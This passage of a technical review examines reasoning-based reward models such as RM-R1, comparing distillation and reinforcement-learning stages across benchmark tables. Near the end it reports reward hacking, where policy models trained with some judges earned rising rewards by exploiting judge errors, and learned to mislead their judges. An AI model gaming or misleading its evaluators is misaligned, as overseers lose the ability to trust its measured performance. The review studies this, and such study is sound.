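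Lai and colleagues first compared RRM-32B, from the Reward Reasoning Models family, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. The two models' accuracy was within a percentage point on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons far more often. They then used each as the reward model for training the same smaller model. The reward rose in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

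The table gives the share of each model's correct verdicts that came with unsound reasons. The models include two RM-R1 models and versions of Qwen3-14B that Lai and colleagues trained.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
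| Qwen3-14B as released | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict reward only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasoning | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

The training runs are especially relevant because Lai and colleagues used RM-R1's data mix plus HelpSteer3, although they trained with PPO instead of GRPO. Rewarding only the verdict raised the 14B model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent but made its reasons worse on all three benchmarks. For the 8B version of Qwen3, however, the share of unsound reasons changed by about two points at most, and on HelpSteer3 it fell slightly.

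The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that a model's reasons can differ from a reference explanation and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini also wrote its explanations to fit a known label, as o3 did for RM-R1's repaired traces. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's checks with those made by humans on 53 cases and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but the test covered only HelpSteer3 and one model.

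Sun and colleagues score judgments without reference explanations by checking whether the claims are supported, cover the important issues and lead to the verdict. They train the model to prefer the best-reasoned judgment to the worst when all the sampled judgments of a pair are right, a case in which the model would learn nothing from GRPO with a verdict-only reward. Their version of Qwen3-8B reached 76.2 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 percent for one trained on the same data using verdicts alone.

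Lai and colleagues tested two RM-R1 models, and the one that went through both stages gave unsound reasons much less often. Distillation on Claude's and o3's traces may explain this, but the two models also have different base models and were trained with different prompts. Lai and colleagues did not test the distilled model without reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether the second stage improved or damaged RM-R1's reasoning.

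## Training runs that leave out a stage

To measure what each part of the training contributes, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with one or more parts left out. Their scores only partly support their conclusion that distillation, reinforcement learning and the instruction to classify each task are all "indispensable".

### Reinforcement learning without distillation

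Three of the versions had a cold start, each with a fuller prompt than the one before. With the plain prompt, the model only has to compare the responses and give a verdict. With the second, it must also write weighted grading criteria (rubrics). With the third, the full chain-of-rubrics prompt, it first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

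| Version of the 32B model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Cold start, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Cold start, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Cold start, rubrics and classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

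Reinforcement learning with the plain prompt accounts for most of the improvement, 3.7 of the 5.6 points between the untrained model and RM-R1. It raises scores by 7.2 points on harder chat and 8.1 on reasoning, though Chen and colleagues write that it "slightly improves" both. Rubrics add 0.6 point to the average and classification another 0.7. Classification helps most on reasoning tasks, where the model solves the problem itself instead of writing criteria.

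Distillation adds the last 0.6 point, which is roughly the standard error of a score near 91, given the number of items in each category. Both models judged the same items, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than two independent tests would be. But each version has only one score, and a second training run with different random choices might shift the result by a similar amount. The cold-start reward also included a point for correct formatting, so distillation may not be the only difference between the last two rows.

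With distillation, the reasoning score falls from 96.3 to 95.2, although Chen and colleagues say that distillation improves performance "across all axes". The scores for safety and harder chat rise by half a point or less. The average rises because the chat score rises by 3.0 points. Chat is the smallest category, with 358 items, so 3.0 points is about 11 verdicts, but each category counts equally in the average. The untrained model had scored 95.8 on chat. Reinforcement learning from a cold start lowered that score, and distillation prevented most of the loss.

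In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the effect was about five times as large as in the current figures. That version gave 89.8 without distillation and 92.9 with it, a gap of 3.1 points. But the four category scores behind the 92.9 average only 91.4, the figure given in later versions. This change appears to correct an arithmetic error, and it reduced the gap by 1.5 points. A higher score for the cold-start model, which skips distillation, reduced it by another point. The revised paper does not explain either change.

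### Distillation without reinforcement learning

A second set of runs covers all three benchmarks. It compares training on reasoning with answer-only fine-tuning.

| Training of the 32B model | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only fine-tuning | About 8,700 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation | About 8,700 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Answer-only fine-tuning | All | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
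| Distillation, then answer-only fine-tuning | All | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | All | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

(The averages are as printed. The three scores in the first row actually average 76.8.)

Distillation on 8,700 pairs gives a higher average score than answer-only fine-tuning on the full dataset, which has about eight times as many pairs. The advantage comes almost entirely from RMB, where distillation leads by 6.1 points. On RewardBench, distillation trails by 1.9 points.

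The last two rows are the paper's best evidence for reinforcement learning as the second stage. Both models went through distillation and then trained on the remaining pairs, so they differ mainly in the method used for that second stage. Reinforcement learning leads by 3.4 points on average. Answer-only fine-tuning lowered the RMB score from 72.0 to 65.4, below that of a model never trained on traces, probably because a model trained to give only the verdict stops writing out its reasoning and so no longer uses what it learned from the traces.

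It is less clear that distillation improved the RMB score, because the paper's tables include no RMB score for the untrained 32B model. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger general-purpose model with no special training as a judge, scored 72.3. The untrained 32B model may already have been close to 72, in which case distillation preserved an ability that answer-only fine-tuning damaged.

### Are both stages indispensable?

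The RewardBench scores from the two sets of runs fit together in one table:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without distillation** | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| **With distillation** | 89.0 | 91.4 |

Distillation adds 3.2 points to the untrained model but only 0.6 to a model that also gets reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adds 5.0 points alone and 2.4 after distillation. The two stages seem to produce much of the same improvement on this benchmark, and leaving out distillation lowers the score less than leaving out reinforcement learning.

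RewardBench is a poor test of this question, though. Answer-only fine-tuning scores 90.9 there, slightly more than the best cold-start model, so the benchmark hardly separates methods that differ by seven points on RMB. Chen and colleagues report only RewardBench scores for the cold-start models. If the best of them scored around 66 on RMB, that would strongly support distillation, whereas a score around 73 would mean distillation is nearly redundant at this size.

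All of these scores also come from the 32B model, which should need distillation the least if small models have the most trouble finding good criteria.

### The models that skipped the first stage

The three DeepSeek-distilled models show what happens when DeepSeek's general training in reasoning replaces a small set of traces about judging.

| Size and group | RewardBench | RM-Bench | of which maths | RMB | Average |
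|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Qwen-Instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B DeepSeek-distilled | 80.1 | 72.4 | 83.9 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B Qwen-Instruct | 88.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B DeepSeek-distilled | 88.9 | 81.5 | 90.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B Qwen-Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B DeepSeek-distilled | 90.9 | 83.9 | 91.8 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The DeepSeek-distilled models score 12 to 17 points higher on maths and are also better at code. They are weaker on RMB at every size and slightly weaker on the chat part of RM-Bench. This is consistent with each kind of distillation mainly helping with the tasks it covers.

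At 7B, the DeepSeek-distilled model is 11.3 points behind on RMB, a much wider gap than at the larger sizes. That fits the idea that small models need examples of good judging, but the base models also differ. DeepSeek built its 7B model on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for maths, which probably hurt its performance on conversation.

At 32B, the DeepSeek-distilled and Qwen-Instruct versions have almost equal averages. A developer training a model for maths would prefer the DeepSeek-distilled version, but the Qwen-Instruct version looks better for general conversation. Lai and colleagues found that the Qwen-Instruct version also gave unsound reasons less often.

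The Reward Reasoning Models were trained without supplied traces to imitate, but they also start from DeepSeek's distilled models, so their training doesn't show that the first stage is unnecessary.

### How large the lead over other models is

According to the abstract of the RM-R1 paper, the models outperform much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by "up to 4.9%". This matches the relative difference between the best RM-R1 average, 81.5, and GPT-4o's 77.7, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The best earlier model, the scalar reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 78.8, which is 2.7 points below the best RM-R1 model.

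RM-Bench supplies this lead. The best RM-R1 model scores 83.9 there, 8.7 points above the best earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Older models still scored higher on the other two benchmarks:

- On RewardBench, six models beat RM-R1's best score of 91.4. INF-ORM reached 95.1. Chen and colleagues mark three of the six, all from Skywork, as possibly contaminated by test data.
- On RMB, GPT-4o scored 73.8 and the best RM-R1 model 73.0.

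The smallest RM-R1 models, at 7B parameters, score below Skywork's 8B scalar model. The better of the two averages 73.9, compared with 77.5 for Skywork's model.

Chen and colleagues also report that larger models gain more from the training. They plot the relative improvement at 7B, 14B and 32B, fit a straight line and extend it to 72B. Three points are too few to establish such a trend, particularly with one training run at each size.

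A further experiment varied the output limit of the 14B DeepSeek-distilled model from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing. Accuracy rose with the limit. Because the training and testing limits always matched, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of longer reasoning during training from its benefit when the model judges.

### The same comparison on a smaller model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each stage alone and with both, a comparison that is missing for the smaller RM-R1 models. Their task was different, since their reward model judges which of two texts is closer to a person's style, given a sample of that person's writing. They trained on about 17,200 pairs and generated the reasoning traces with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They discarded traces that contradicted the label, whereas the RM-R1 team used o3 to write new ones.

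| Training | News articles | Mixed genres | Genres absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Distillation only | 86.1% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7% | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| Both | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

Here, training with both stages scores 10 to 12 points higher than reinforcement learning alone and 7 to 10 points higher than distillation alone. On RewardBench, adding distillation to reinforcement learning improves the 32B RM-R1 model by 0.6 points. The largest gains are on the unfamiliar genres (blogs, interviews and chat logs), which suggests that the combined training does more than fit the model more closely to its data.

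Model size and the task may each explain part of the contrast with RM-R1. The untrained 7B model had much more room to improve on writing style than the 32B model had on RewardBench. The pairs are also partly artificial, since some preferred texts are writing samples with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and a model may recognise these without judging style. The tests are small, with 334 pairs from five authors for the first two columns and 439 pairs from three authors for the last. Gaps of ten points are too large to be chance variation among the pairs, but three authors are too few to support general conclusions about style.

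Li and colleagues also describe how the judgments changed. After distillation alone, the model applied the criteria from its training traces in a fixed order. After reinforcement learning, it found new criteria for particular authors, prioritized the most relevant ones, and sometimes reversed its first impression. The fixed order is the overfitting that the RM-R1 paper gives as its reason for a second stage, and the later changes are the remedy that stage is meant to provide. However, the evidence is a selection of examples rather than counts.

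Li and colleagues also tested a 7B RM-R1 model, which scored 89.8, 88.2 and 89.7 percent in the three columns without any training for this task. It beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 12 to 17 points and also beat the version they had distilled for judging style. They do not say which of the two 7B RM-R1 models they used, so the result supports RM-R1's training in general more than either version of it.

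### Judges in actual use

All of these experiments measure a reward model's accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well reward models train other language models, with and without a distillation stage. (They are a group at Meta and Yale, not the Skywork team.)

One study used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a reference judge that scores answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some trained first on the reference judge's reasoning and then with GRPO, while others trained with GRPO alone. Each smaller judge then served as the reward model for training several language models, and the reference judge graded the resulting models.

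The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the language models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, both stages | 85.94 | High |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Not high |
| 8B, both stages | 89.34 | High |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Not high |
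| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.72 | Not high |

In the three failed cases, the language models received higher and higher rewards from the judge used to train them, but the reference judge did not rate them highly. This is called reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement but had very different effects in training, and the 14B judge failed despite having the highest agreement. RM-R1's 0.6-point gain on RewardBench therefore cannot show that distillation is unimportant, since a small difference on a static test can accompany a large one in use. The 14B judge's failure also suggests that good criteria are not enough if the judge does not reason about how the answers meet them. Longer reasoning also helped, as judges trained on traces of about 980 tokens produced better-rated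 language models than those trained on traces of 200 or 43 tokens.

The result favours distillation less than it appears to. The reference judge wrote the reasoning traces, decided the labels and graded the final language models, which gave an obvious advantage to a judge that had copied its reasoning. RM-R1 does not have this advantage, because its traces and labels came from different sources. Liu and colleagues also found that language models can earn high scores by learning to mislead their judges, including the reference judge, so a high score in the table does not prove that a model's answers are good.

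Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after distillation mainly fixed the form of the output. After distillation, 5 to 10 percent of the judgments were malformed, for example because the model repeated itself without stopping, and reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1 percent. This contrasts with the writing-style experiment, where new criteria appeared. The difference may be due to the amount of distillation, which may have left little for reinforcement learning to add. The judges in this study learned from about 164,000 traces, almost ten times as many as the writing-style model and nearly twenty times as many as RM-R1.

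Chen and colleagues do not report training any language model with RM-R1 as its reward model. Doing so would take a lot of computation, because RM-R1 compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Eight answers to the same prompt form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. When Liu and colleagues tried a pairwise judge, training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores each answer separately.
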